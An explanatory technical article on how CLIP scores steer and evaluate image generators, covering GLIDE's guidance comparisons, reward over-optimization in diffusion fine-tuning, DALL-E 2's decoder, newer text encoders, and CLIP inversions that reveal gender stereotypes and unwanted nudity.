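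VQGAN can produce incoherent layouts. Lao Beyer and colleagues ran the search with several generators, starting from photographs that already somewhat resembled the prompt. They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a set of pictures with those of real photographs, with lower scores being better.

| What the search adjusted | FID | CLIP score | SigLIP score |
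|---|---|---|---|
| 32 codes for the whole picture | 15.1 | 0.39 | 2.53 |
| 128 codes for the whole picture | 22.3 | 0.42 | 2.39 |
| VQGAN's grid of local codes | 34.3 | 0.44 | 2.42 |

The pictures made with a VQGAN grid were the least realistic, and Lao Beyer and colleagues describe such pictures as often spatially incoherent. Yet the VQGAN pictures had the highest CLIP score, and their SigLIP score was almost the same as that of the pictures made with the 32 codes. If people judge the more coherent pictures to be better matches to the prompt, CLIP's average scores rank the two sets in the wrong order. SigLIP may have the same weakness, because it was also trained to match pictures with captions.

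The comparison is limited because the generators differ in more than layout, FID also reflects texture, and the search used random crops but not VQGAN-CLIP's full set of distortions. Crowson and colleagues' examples show that those distortions make VQGAN's pictures more coherent. But with TiTok's 32 codes, the search produced coherent pictures even without augmentations, so the coherence must have come largely from the generator.

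## GLIDE sets human judges against the CLIP score

A second network such as SigLIP can expose some of CLIP's errors, but it may share others. In December 2021, Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI used human judges instead. They made pictures with their text-to-image diffusion model, GLIDE, steering some with CLIP and the rest with a method that didn't use it. The pictures steered with CLIP got higher CLIP scores, but the judges preferred the others.

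### Two ways to steer a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise remains, and the model learns to predict the noise in a picture at any stage. The program makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. GLIDE took 250 steps in most of its tests. Its main model has 3.5 billion parameters and uses the prompt for every prediction. It produces pictures 64 pixels wide, which a second model enlarges to 256.

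Guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. *CLIP guidance* does this with the gradient of the CLIP score. Let $x_t$ be the noisy picture at step $t$ and $p$ the prompt. The model's prediction gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the slightly cleaner picture that comes next, and CLIP guidance shifts the mean:

$$\hat\mu(x_t\mid p) = \mu(x_t\mid p) + w\,\Sigma(x_t\mid p)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(p)\big)$$

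Here $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's encoders, and the guidance scale $w$ sets how strongly CLIP influences the image. VQGAN-CLIP's search follows a similar gradient, but here the diffusion model also updates the image at each step, which pulls it back towards ordinary-looking images.

*Classifier-free guidance* doesn't use CLIP. The diffusion model predicts the noise $\epsilon$ twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\emptyset$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

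$$\hat\epsilon(x_t\mid p) = \epsilon(x_t\mid\emptyset) + w\,\big(\epsilon(x_t\mid p)-\epsilon(x_t\mid\emptyset)\big)$$

If the model predicts 0.2 for one colour value without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale of 3 gives 0.5, while a scale of 1 gives 0.3, the same as no guidance. To teach GLIDE to work without a prompt, the team replaced 20% of the captions with empty text in a final round of training.

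In theory, both methods should push a picture in the same direction. Classifier-free guidance favours pictures that the prompt makes more probable, those with a high ratio $P(x_t\mid p)/P(x_t)$. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals $P(p\mid x_t)/P(p)$, and an ideal CLIP's scaled score is the logarithm of that ratio plus a constant. If the two methods produce different pictures at matching strengths, at least one network's estimate of how well prompts and pictures match must be wrong.

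Noise in half-finished pictures is one likely source of error, so Nichol and colleagues trained their own CLIP models on noisy pictures and gave the image encoder the noise level as an extra input. Their comparison with the public CLIP used a popular program by Katherine Crowson, which worked at a different resolution, so the noise training may not be the only reason their own method did as well or better.

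### A higher score and fewer votes

For its main comparison, GLIDE used captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and measured the CLIP score and FID at different guidance scales. At a given FID, CLIP guidance could reach a much higher CLIP score than classifier-free guidance. Classifier-free guidance did better on other automatic measures of quality and variety.

Human judges then compared two pictures at a time and picked the one that looked more like a photograph or, in a separate test, the one that matched the caption better. Each test had 1,000 comparisons, and a tie counted as half a win for each method. Both methods used the guidance scale that people had preferred in earlier rounds of voting, which was 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance.

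The team converted the votes to Elo ratings, which chess players also use:

| Judged on | Classifier-free guidance | CLIP guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 82.7 | −73.2 | −88.6 |
| Caption match | 110.9 | 29.3 | −106.2 |

Only the differences between ratings matter. A method with rating $R_i$ should beat one with rating $R_j$ with probability

$$P(i\text{ beats }j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

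GLIDE prints the formula with the two ratings swapped, which would make the lower-rated method the likely winner. With the ratings in the correct order, classifier-free guidance beats CLIP guidance about 71% of the time on realism and 62% on caption match. CLIP guidance beats no guidance about 69% of the time on caption match, but only 52% on realism.

The 69% shows that CLIP's gradient carried information about the prompt, even though the unguided model already used the prompt. But people judged that pictures made with classifier-free guidance matched their captions better than those made with CLIP guidance, so CLIP guidance's higher CLIP scores overstated how well its pictures matched.

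Using the CLIP score only to choose between finished pictures also helped. Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with DALL-E, OpenAI's text-to-image model from January 2021. With DALL-E at its standard sampling setting, people preferred GLIDE's picture as a match for the caption 83% of the time. This fell to 71% when CLIP selected the best of many DALL-E pictures for each caption. The preference for GLIDE on realism barely changed, from 91% to 89%. Choosing between pictures is a much weaker form of optimization than following a gradient, because the choice is limited to pictures DALL-E has already generated.

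### Whether the pictures were adversarial

Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial images for the CLIP model that computed the score, so they ran the human test to check. The votes show that the higher score did not mean better matches, but not what raised the score.

A noise-trained ViT-L working on 64-pixel pictures guided the synthesis, while a different network, OpenAI's public ViT-B/16, computed the score. Patterns that exploit one network's exact weights often fail on another, as Gupta and colleagues' dotted pictures did. CLIP guidance may instead have exploited errors that the two networks share, such as a bias toward certain textures or written words. Shared errors are more likely because half of the noise-trained network's data came from the public CLIP's training set.

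The votes and the scores also come from different pictures. The team measured the CLIP score on 64-pixel pictures over a range of scales, while people compared enlarged pictures made at one scale per method. Enlarging a picture may change the fine detail that its score depends on. People may also judge a more realistic picture to be a better match even if it contains the same objects, so some of the 62% could come from realism.

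Rescoring the same pictures after cropping or compressing them would have been a more direct test. If the extra score had disappeared while the pictures still looked the same to people, it would have come from fragile patterns. If it had remained, a broader error in CLIP would have been more likely.

### Ratings that favour CLIP guidance

In 2022, Crowson and colleagues reported human ratings that seem to contradict GLIDE's result. People rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched twelve prompts. The comparison included minDALL-E, a smaller, independent version of DALL-E.

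| Method | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | 4.6 |
| GLIDE with CLIP guidance | 3.3 |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 |
| GLIDE with classifier-free guidance | 2.3 |

VQGAN-CLIP had the highest rating on eleven of the twelve prompts. For GLIDE, CLIP guidance beat classifier-free guidance on ten prompts and tied with it on the other two, whereas OpenAI had found classifier-free guidance better.

The two studies used different versions of GLIDE. OpenAI refused the team access to the full model, so they tested the public one, which has 300 million parameters in its main part. OpenAI had removed pictures of people, violent images and some hate symbols from the public model's training data. Classifier-free guidance can only exaggerate what the diffusion model has learned about a prompt, so it works less well when the model has learned little. CLIP guidance adds what a second network has learned from different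 training data.

The filtered data and the choice of prompts seem to be more important reasons than the model's size. Nichol and colleagues also trained a 300-million-parameter model on their full data, and classifier-free guidance raised its Elo rating for caption match from −136.4 to 70.9. That corresponds to beating the unguided version about 77% of the time.

The prompts asked for art rather than everyday photographs, for example "an astronaut in the style of van Gogh" and "pickled eggs, tempera on wood". CLIP had learned a lot about artists and styles from web captions. When a prompt named a painter, the public GLIDE often produced something like a photograph, such as realistic rice fields for Hokusai. Crowson and colleagues told their raters to rank a good picture that missed the prompt below a worse one that matched it, so realism could not make up for a missing style. However, this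 instruction can't explain the whole reversal, because classifier-free guidance had also won on caption match in OpenAI's test.

Some choices in the comparison favoured VQGAN-CLIP, and others favoured the other models. The team chose the prompts based on their experience with such models, though without knowing how each model would perform on them. But they showed the best of five pictures from each of the other models and only the result of a single attempt with VQGAN-CLIP.

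The ratings show that optimizing the CLIP score can produce pictures that people consider good matches for the prompts, especially artistic ones. The team didn't compare the ratings with CLIP scores, so we can't tell whether the scores exaggerated how good the matches were.

### Training newer models on CLIP-based scores

Developers can also train the image model itself, adjusting its weights so that its pictures score higher. They call a score used this way a *reward*. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses the plain cosine between CLIP's embeddings as one of five rewards. Two of the others, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, are CLIP models that their developers trained further on people's choices between pictures. Errors in these two scores can come from those choices as well as from CLIP.

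*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, by Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the clearest recent comparison with human judgement. They used five methods to train FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Five trained annotators then rated the pictures for each of 500 prompts. The table also gives scores on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the requested colours and numbers.

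| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.678 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 29.4% |

The first four methods raised the score but lowered the share of pictures that people rated excellent, although the drop for DRaFT-LV is small enough to be due to chance. SRPO left the score unchanged and raised the share more than fivefold. The comparison may favour SRPO, because the team developed both it and Direct-Align and wrote its own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. But that doesn't explain why people rated Direct-Align's pictures worse than the untrained model's.

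SRPO uses the same reward network differently. It scores each picture against two versions of the prompt, one with wanted words added, such as "Realistic photo", and one with unwanted words, such as "CG Render". With $x$ for the picture's embedding and $u_1$ and $u_2$ for those of the two prompts, the reward is

$$x\cdot u_1 - x\cdot u_2 = x\cdot(u_1-u_2)$$

If a reddish tint raises both scores by 0.02, it adds nothing to the reward, while a realistic skin texture that raises only the first score still increases it. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones and that PickScore favours purple pictures. SRPO also made pictures more realistic and detailed with plain CLIP as the reward, though less so than with the preference-trained scores.

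The team also varied which denoising steps they trained. Early steps set the layout, and late steps fill in texture and colour. With PickScore as the reward, training only the last quarter of the steps produced significantly more pictures that annotators marked as too smooth, too saturated or lacking in detail. It seems easier to raise the reward by changing surface appearance than by changing content, much as faint pixel changes could raise the plain CLIP score.

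Strong optimization can also damage objects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro with HPSv2 as the reward. The score rose at first, but the pictures became oversaturated, and the automatic measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Some pictures contained duplicated limbs or distorted tennis rackets. To check whether HPSv2 could detect such faults, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with visible faults and one without. HPSv2 scored the intact picture higher in 108 pairs (53%), close to the 50% expected from guessing.

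The same kinds of fault appeared when Hong and colleagues used an object detector as the reward instead, so CLIP isn't the only cause. Combining the detector with HPSv2 helped only partly. On a separate benchmark, HPSv2 alone raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, so a flawed reward can still bring some improvement. Adding a reward designed to recognise malformed pictures, which chose correctly in 80% of the pairs, raised it to 0.58.

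Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tested an explanation close to the one OpenAI had proposed for GLIDE. If training finds adversarial images, a tiny change to a picture should be enough to destroy its high reward. They measured this *sharpness* as the largest drop in the reward $r$ that a change $\delta$ smaller than $\rho$ can cause:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho} r(x+\delta)\Big]$$

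Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked the sharpness of the reward during training. Pictures with a sharper reward scored lower on two other preference models, PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). The correlation alone proves little, since the sharpness and the scores could both have changed over time for unrelated reasons. But when Kim and Sim trained on the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of each picture, the other scores improved too. This supports the adversarial explanation more strongly, though neither score is a human judgement and PickScore is based on CLIP. Their remedy resembles AugCLIP, but it uses the worst nearby change instead of an average over random ones.

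Strongly raising a CLIP score does not always make other scores worse. *FASTER* edited faces by raising the CLIP score and reached an average of 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the best rival method. Its edits also had the highest ImageReward of the seven methods, but the second-lowest HPSv2 score.

Classifier-free guidance can also inflate CLIP-based scores, even though it never uses CLIP's gradient. *Guidance Matters* (2026) varied the guidance scale in Stable Diffusion XL. For "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score rose from 31.5 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.6 at a scale of 20, although the pictures became oversaturated and worse in quality. CLIPScore also tended to rise with the scale. Some of that rise probably reflects closer matches to the prompt, because GenEval improved from 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 to 59.6% at about 14, but the scores don't drop enough when the picture is damaged.

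*Guidance Matters* shows how easily this can mislead, using a guidance method designed to score well without improving pictures. On one set of 3,200 prompts, the method's pictures got higher HPSv2 scores than those from ordinary classifier-free guidance 67% of the time. The figure fell to 47% when the ordinary method's scale was raised to match the new method's effective strength.

A reward built on a larger network may be harder to exploit. *HPSv3* (2025) replaces CLIP with a vision-language model trained on human preferences, and reports less reward exploitation than with HPSv2 or PickScore under the same training method. But a better network can't correct flaws in the preferences it learns from. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that preference models rated pictures with attractive faces higher even when the pictures had visible faults. Image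 models trained on such preferences could produce an attractive face even when the prompt asked for something else.

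## DALL-E 2 and the information left in CLIP's embedding

In April 2022, four months after GLIDE, OpenAI published a text-to-image system that uses CLIP without following the gradient of its score. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) calls the design unCLIP, and OpenAI released a version of it as DALL-E 2. Part of the system turns a CLIP embedding back into a picture, so it can help show what an embedding still contains when CLIP misclassifies a picture, as with the apple labelled "iPod".

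### From caption to embedding to picture

DALL-E 2 makes a picture in two stages. A network called the *prior* turns the caption into the embedding of a possible picture, and a network called the *decoder* turns this embedding into an actual picture. (This prior is unrelated to the image priors that steer a search.) With $p$ for the caption, $z$ for the picture's embedding and $x$ for the picture, the design splits the task like this:

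$$P(x\mid p) = P(z\mid p)\,P(x\mid z,p)$$

Ramesh and colleagues tried two priors, and the better one is a diffusion model that works on embeddings instead of pixels. It learns to recover a real picture's embedding from a noisy version of it, along with the caption and the caption's embedding. To make a new picture, the system samples two embeddings and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the caption's embedding. CLIP's score still plays a small part, but choosing between two samples gives little opportunity to exploit errors in that score.

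The decoder is GLIDE's main model, modified to take a CLIP embedding as well as a caption. Two more models enlarge its pictures from 64 to 1,024 pixels on each side.

The prior helps even though the caption already has a CLIP embedding, because the decoder learned only from picture embeddings, which the modality gap separates from caption embeddings. In Ramesh and colleagues' tests with small models, the full system had an FID of 7.99 (lower is better), compared with 16.55 when the same decoder received caption embeddings directly. A decoder trained on caption embeddings from the start reached 9.16.

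Unlike a search, the decoder doesn't try to raise a score. Ignoring the caption, and with $f$ for CLIP's image encoder, a perfect decoder would sample pictures according to

$$P(x\mid z)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}P(x) & \text{if } f(x)=z\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Among pictures with the right embedding, the decoder would mostly produce the kinds that are common in its training data. CLIP can give a white sheet with a few coloured dots a high score for "dog", but hardly any training picture looks like that, so the decoder would almost never produce one. The prior was also trained on real pictures, so it produces an embedding typical of pictures with the given caption, which is some way from the embedding closest to the caption.

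### What the decoder drew for the labelled apple

The decoder can also work from the embedding of an existing picture, without the prior. If it generates several pictures from one embedding, the features that stay the same in all of them are probably in the embedding, and those that vary probably aren't. For example, the pictures it generated from a surrealist painting with a clock kept the clock and the style but changed smaller details.

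Ramesh and colleagues did this with apple photographs from OpenAI's study of typographic attacks. They used a new, larger CLIP model, which gave these probabilities when it had to choose between three labels:

| Photograph | Granny Smith | iPod | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple without a label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

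For the apple labelled "iPod", the decoder still drew apples most of the time, and it never drew an iPod.

The probabilities make the apple seem to have vanished from the embedding, but they exaggerate a modest difference. If this CLIP multiplies cosines by about 100, as the earlier models did, odds of 5,000 to 1 mean that the cosine for "iPod" was only about 0.085 higher than the cosine for "Granny Smith". The choice between the two labels also depends on a single number:

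$$z\cdot u_{\text{iPod}} - z\cdot u_{\text{apple}} = z\cdot(u_{\text{iPod}}-u_{\text{apple}})$$

where $u_{\text{iPod}}$ and $u_{\text{apple}}$ are the embeddings of the two captions. The decoder receives all 1,024 numbers in the embedding. A written word can change this one difference a lot and still leave much of the embedding as it would be for an ordinary apple. On this reading, the object survives in the embedding, and the comparison with captions gives the word too much weight.

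The decoder's training might also explain the apples. It learned which pictures usually go with which embeddings, so it fills in missing details with whatever is most common. If the embedding recorded only something round and green with a stalk, the decoder would probably still draw an apple. It may also be bad at drawing iPods. Its training data left out the collection used for the original CLIP, because including it had made the generated pictures worse, and the remaining data may contain few iPods. Decoding the embedding of a photograph of a real iPod would test whether the decoder can draw one.

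Some information about the apple may even have bypassed the embedding. To make variations of a photograph, Ramesh and colleagues first run the decoder backwards, which gives a noise pattern containing what the embedding leaves out. They then generate new images from the embedding and this pattern, adding fresh noise as they go. If they made the apple images this way, the pattern could have supplied traces of the original shape or colour. Starting from completely new noise would rule this out.

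The projections by Materzyńska and colleagues avoid both problems because they recovered mislabelled objects without a decoder, so the apple probably was in the embedding. But written words can also influence a decoder. *Not Just Text* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that adding words to photographs of faces changed what an unCLIP model generated from them, although it measured this with the CLIP score, which itself responds to letters.

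Ramesh and colleagues also decoded simplified embeddings into images, keeping only the directions in which embeddings vary most, from 20 up to 320 of them. With few directions, the image of one scene showed food and perhaps a container, which became tomatoes and a bottle as they added more. About 319 of the 1,024 directions held nearly all the information. The kinds of object in a scene seem to account for the largest differences between embeddings, and the exact form of those objects for much smaller ones.

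### Swapped colours and misspelled signs

Human judges compared images from unCLIP, the design behind DALL-E 2, with images from GLIDE, which generates images directly from the caption. They preferred unCLIP 48.9% of the time for realism, 45.3% for caption match, and 70.5% for variety. Generating images from a CLIP embedding thus seems to have made them match their captions slightly less well.

The drawback is clearest in attribute binding. Given the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", unCLIP put the colours on the wrong cubes more often than GLIDE did. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this happens because CLIP's embedding "does not explicitly bind attributes to objects". They tested this by encoding pictures of such scenes and decoding them again. The reconstructions swapped the colours of two objects or got their relative sizes wrong. The prior can't have caused these errors, because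 the reconstructions didn't use it.

The decoder may be what mixes up the colours, since classifiers trained by Koishigarina and colleagues could read each object's colour from CLIP's embeddings of simple scenes. They used a different CLIP model from DALL-E 2's, so the two results don't strictly conflict. If DALL-E 2's embedding does record which object has which colour, swapping the colours may change it only slightly, and a decoder can miss small differences without drawing much worse on average. This would be consistent with the DALL-E 2 paper's suggestion that the embedding does not "explicitly" bind attributes to objects.

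Ramesh and colleagues kept GLIDE's text encoder in the decoder, expecting the caption to help the decoder learn what CLIP fails to capture, such as binding, but the caption made little difference. Perhaps the decoder learned to rely on the embedding because the caption adds little to it for most training pictures.

The other persistent failure was spelling. For "A sign that says deep learning", unCLIP drew signs with jumbled letters. Ramesh and colleagues propose two causes:

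- CLIP's embedding may not record the spelling of written words precisely.
- The system splits captions into chunks of several letters, called *tokens*, so it never receives the individual letters. It has to learn how to write each token from training pictures that contain it.

CLIP's embedding does hold a good deal of information about spelling. When Materzyńska and colleagues gave a public CLIP model cropped photographs of real-world words, it picked the right word from 1,000 candidates 69.4% of the time. When they projected the embedding to 64 of its 512 dimensions, accuracy was 64.6%. However, recognising a word among candidates takes less information than writing every letter correctly, so the first explanation may still be partly right.

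Low resolution may have added to the problem. If a sign is 40 pixels wide in the 64-pixel picture, the 13 characters of "deep learning" get about three pixels each. The models that enlarge the picture don't receive the caption, so they can't correct the letters.

### Better pictures from a model that never saw one

A month later, Google published Imagen (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*), which makes these explanations easier to compare. Imagen has no CLIP embedding between the prompt and the image. It encodes the prompt with T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, and passes the vectors for all the tokens to a diffusion model.

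Saharia and colleagues wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts in 11 categories, and showed people pictures from Imagen and DALL-E 2. In seven categories, people clearly preferred Imagen for how well its pictures matched the captions. Its lead was especially large for colours, positions and written text. The team also confirmed that GLIDE binds colours to objects considerably better than DALL-E 2 does.

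Imagen also starts with pictures 64 pixels wide, and T5 also splits words into tokens, so neither feature alone can explain DALL-E 2's poor spelling. However, Imagen's enlarging models do take the prompt as input, which may help with letters.

To isolate the effect of the text encoder, Saharia and colleagues trained two smaller diffusion models, one with T5-XXL and one with CLIP's text encoder. They used CLIP's vectors for all the tokens instead of a single vector for the whole prompt. The two models had similar CLIP scores and FIDs on everyday captions. On DrawBench, people preferred the T5 model for how well its images matched the prompts in all 11 categories. CLIP's text encoder therefore seems to be a weakness even when the prompt isn't reduced to one vector. But T5-XXL has 4.6 billion parameters and CLIP's text encoder only about 124 million, so the encoder's size may matter as much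 as how it was trained.

### CLIP's place in later generators

Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, made CLIP's text encoder a standard part of image generators. It uses neither CLIP scores nor CLIP's image embeddings to guide generation. Later models added language models and then began to drop CLIP (*oboro*, 2025; Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, 2026).

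| Generator | What reads the prompt |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5-XXL and two CLIP text encoders |
| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL and one summary vector from CLIP |
| FLUX.2 | A language model, such as Mistral or Qwen3 |

Some newer generators have no separate text encoder. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, from June 2026, handles text tokens and pixels in a single network, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *国产厂商第一，全球第二！* *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) still uses CLIP, in a multilingual version for Chinese prompts, on the grounds that CLIP and image generators both learn from captioned pictures.

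The image network can also work out which word belongs to which, so a better text encoder is only one way to improve binding. To test this, Spingarn and colleagues removed the context from the prompt's vectors by replacing each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. The new vectors for "a white box on a black box" still contain information about the words and their order, but the vector for "white" doesn't depend on which box it describes.

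Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 could still distinguish this prompt from its reverse. Spingarn and colleagues then had another AI model compare pictures made with the altered and the full vectors. In most tests, it rated the picture from the altered vectors as equal or better at least 65% of the time. For the full vectors, the figure was usually between 70% and 90%. With the altered vectors, two older generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1, scored only 4% and 0.2%. The newer image networks evidently do much of the binding themselves. DALL-E 2's decoder had little chance to do so because most of the information it used had already passed through one vector.

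The text encoder can still make a difference. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) added descriptions of each object's position to the prompts for two generators. This improved colour binding about a third as much in Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, as in Sana, which uses the language model Gemma. The paper attributes the gap to CLIP's poor handling of binding and position, but the generators also differ in other ways.

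Image models have become much better at spelling. The Chinese developer Qwen (2025) reports that its Qwen-Image model can write several lines or whole paragraphs in a picture. In 2026, the image company Everypixel had 13 professionals test leading models. Rebules (2026) writes in *Best AI Image Models 2026* that garbled text and wrong numbers of objects were becoming less common among the best of them.

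Text rendering can still improve. In August 2026, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 led the text-rendering ranking on Arena, a site where people vote between models' pictures, with a rating of 1374. The previous version came second with 1284 (钟, 2026, *微软发布MAI-Image-2.6图像生成模型*). By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the new version's text about 63% of the time. Lettering is also where the text encoder's context still matters most. In the tests by Spingarn and colleagues, prompts that asked for written words did worst without it, and the altered vectors were rated equal or better only 24% to 37% of the time. A word in quotation marks normally gets a different vector, which helps the image network write the word instead of drawing the thing it names.

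## Inverted CLIP models show stereotypes and lose word order

In March 2024, Kazemi and colleagues used *inversions* to look for stereotypes, sexual content and confused word order in CLIP. An inversion searches the pixels directly for a picture whose embedding matches a prompt. DALL-E 2 instead uses a decoder, which draws on its own training pictures to fill in details that the CLIP embedding leaves open. An inversion has no decoder, so if the prompt doesn't specify whether a nurse is a man or a woman, that detail has to come from CLIP's score or from the search.

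### From 64 pixels to 224

Their search maximizes

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\cos\big(f(A_k(x)),\,g(p)\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)\;-\;\beta\,\lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $p$ is the prompt, and $A_1(x)$ to $A_b(x)$ are augmented copies of the picture. The program rotates, shifts, rescales and recolours each copy, and adds noise about half the time. The total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(x)$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle. The last term adds up the sizes of all the pixel values, which pushes values that hardly affect the score towards zero.

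The search starts from random noise and takes 3,400 steps. The picture is 64 pixels wide for the first 900 steps, 128 for the next 900 and 224 for the last 1,600. At 64 pixels, the search adjusts about a twelfth as many numbers as at full size, so it has to settle the large shapes before it can add fine detail. (A later method optimizes several resolutions at once.)

Many of the results are recognisable. The prompt "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced a matching picture, "an interested person" produced someone with enlarged ears, and a person jumping in a park came out blurred. Most of the pictures came from OpenAI's ViT-B/16. CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million captioned pictures gave much poorer results than OpenAI's, trained on 400 million, though this comparison rests on only a few examples.

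The augmentations greatly affect the result. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), a search with ordinary CLIP models produced mostly noise without them, but optimizing many augmented copies together could produce meaningful pictures.

### Students, nurses and mechanics

Kazemi and colleagues made 100 inversions for each of ten prompts that didn't mention gender. A second CLIP model, ViT-B/32, then classified each picture as a man or a woman.

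| Prompt | Classed as a woman, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A successful student in university | 2 |
| A person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| A person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| A thief, dangerous person, criminal | 4 |
| A nurse in the pediatric ward | 100 |
| A kindergarten teacher in the colorful classroom | 100 |
| A midwife in the delivery room | 100 |
| A firefighter at the scene of a blazing fire | 1 |
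| A construction worker at a bustling construction site | 1 |
| A mechanic in the busy auto repair shop | 3 |

The other 98 students were men. (One picture caption in the study gives 100, but its text and table agree on 98.)

Prompts about high pay, low pay and crime all produced men about equally often, so they don't support reading the figure for students as an association between men and success. When a prompt doesn't specify gender, inverting CLIP seems to produce a man unless people associate the job with women.

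Using a second CLIP model to label the pictures is a weakness, because it may share the first model's associations. It might label a blurry figure in a hard hat "man" because of the hat, and it had no option for unclear cases. But when the prompt specified the gender, as in "a male nurse", the labels agreed with it at least 98% of the time, so the labeller did not rely on clothing and setting alone. Those figures probably had clearer signs of gender than the others, so this result doesn't show how the labeller treats ambiguous ones. Labels from people would settle the question.

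### Why a maximum exaggerates

Even with perfect labels, the 98% figure would not measure how strongly CLIP associates students with men. Suppose the best pictures of a male student score 0.31 for the prompt and the best pictures of a female student score 0.30. A search that always finds the highest score would produce a picture of a man every time, and would still do so if the scores were 0.301 and 0.300.

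If CLIP had to choose which of the two pictures belongs to the prompt, it would give the man a probability of 73% with the larger gap and 52.5% with the smaller one, which is hardly a preference. Inversion raises both to nearly 100%.

A small gap could come from how people write captions. An ideal CLIP scores a picture by how likely its caption is, regardless of how common such pictures are. Suppose people are twice as likely to write "a mechanic" for a photograph of a male mechanic as for one of a female mechanic, which they tend to caption "a female mechanic". The gap in cosine would then be $\ln 2/100$, or about 0.007, even if the web had equally many photographs of both. This captioning pattern is a guess, but it would also explain why "a person" comes out as a man.

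Each search starts from different noise and can stop at a peak below the highest score, so the share of men also depends on which peaks are easiest to reach. If the coarse shapes of a male student emerge more readily at 64 pixels, men could dominate even if finished images of women scored slightly higher. The 98% is therefore good evidence that CLIP and the search together favor men, but it is a poor measure of how strongly they do.

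Kazemi and colleagues could have measured the gap more directly by scoring the inversions for "a successful male student" and "a successful female student" against the neutral prompt. Scoring matched photographs of male and female students would be better still, because in practice people rely on CLIP's scores for photographs. Kazemi and colleagues warn that CLIP's behavior in inversions may not appear in its other uses.

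### Sexual content from harmless prompts

Some inversions contained nudity that the prompt did not ask for. Kazemi and colleagues report bras and partial nudity in many of the pictures for "A successful female student in university". They counted such cases with Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which flags pictures as not safe for work. It flagged pictures for "The map of the African continent" and "A scientist conducting groundbreaking research". For "A beautiful landscape", it flagged the results of three runs that started from different noise.

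They also inverted the names of nine celebrities, 100 times each, with three ViT-B/16 models trained on different data. Averaged over the five women and the four men, the filter flagged these shares:

| Training data | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 66.2% | 14.0% |
| LAION-400M | 36.8% | 11.0% |
| LAION-2B | 17.2% | 10.5% |

Figures for individual people varied widely around the averages. With OpenAI's model, the women's figures ranged from 9 to 94 out of 100, and the lowest was below the figures for two of the men. With the LAION-2B model, one man's name led to more flagged pictures than four of the five women's names.

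The filter is itself based on CLIP, which is listed as the parent model in *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* by CompVis, the research group that shared the filter. According to a description of Stable Diffusion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the filter compares each finished picture with a hidden list of concepts in CLIP's embedding space. The weights in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* take up 608 megabytes, or about 304 million numbers at two bytes each. That matches the size of ViT-L/14's image encoder, so the filter probably uses a larger CLIP than the ones Kazemi and colleagues inverted.

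A CLIP-based filter may misjudge pictures optimized against another CLIP model. If the two models share an error, a flesh-coloured texture that means nothing to a person could trigger the filter. The filter also flags harmless pictures of a more ordinary kind, and Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, chose not to use it for measurements because it flagged too many of them.

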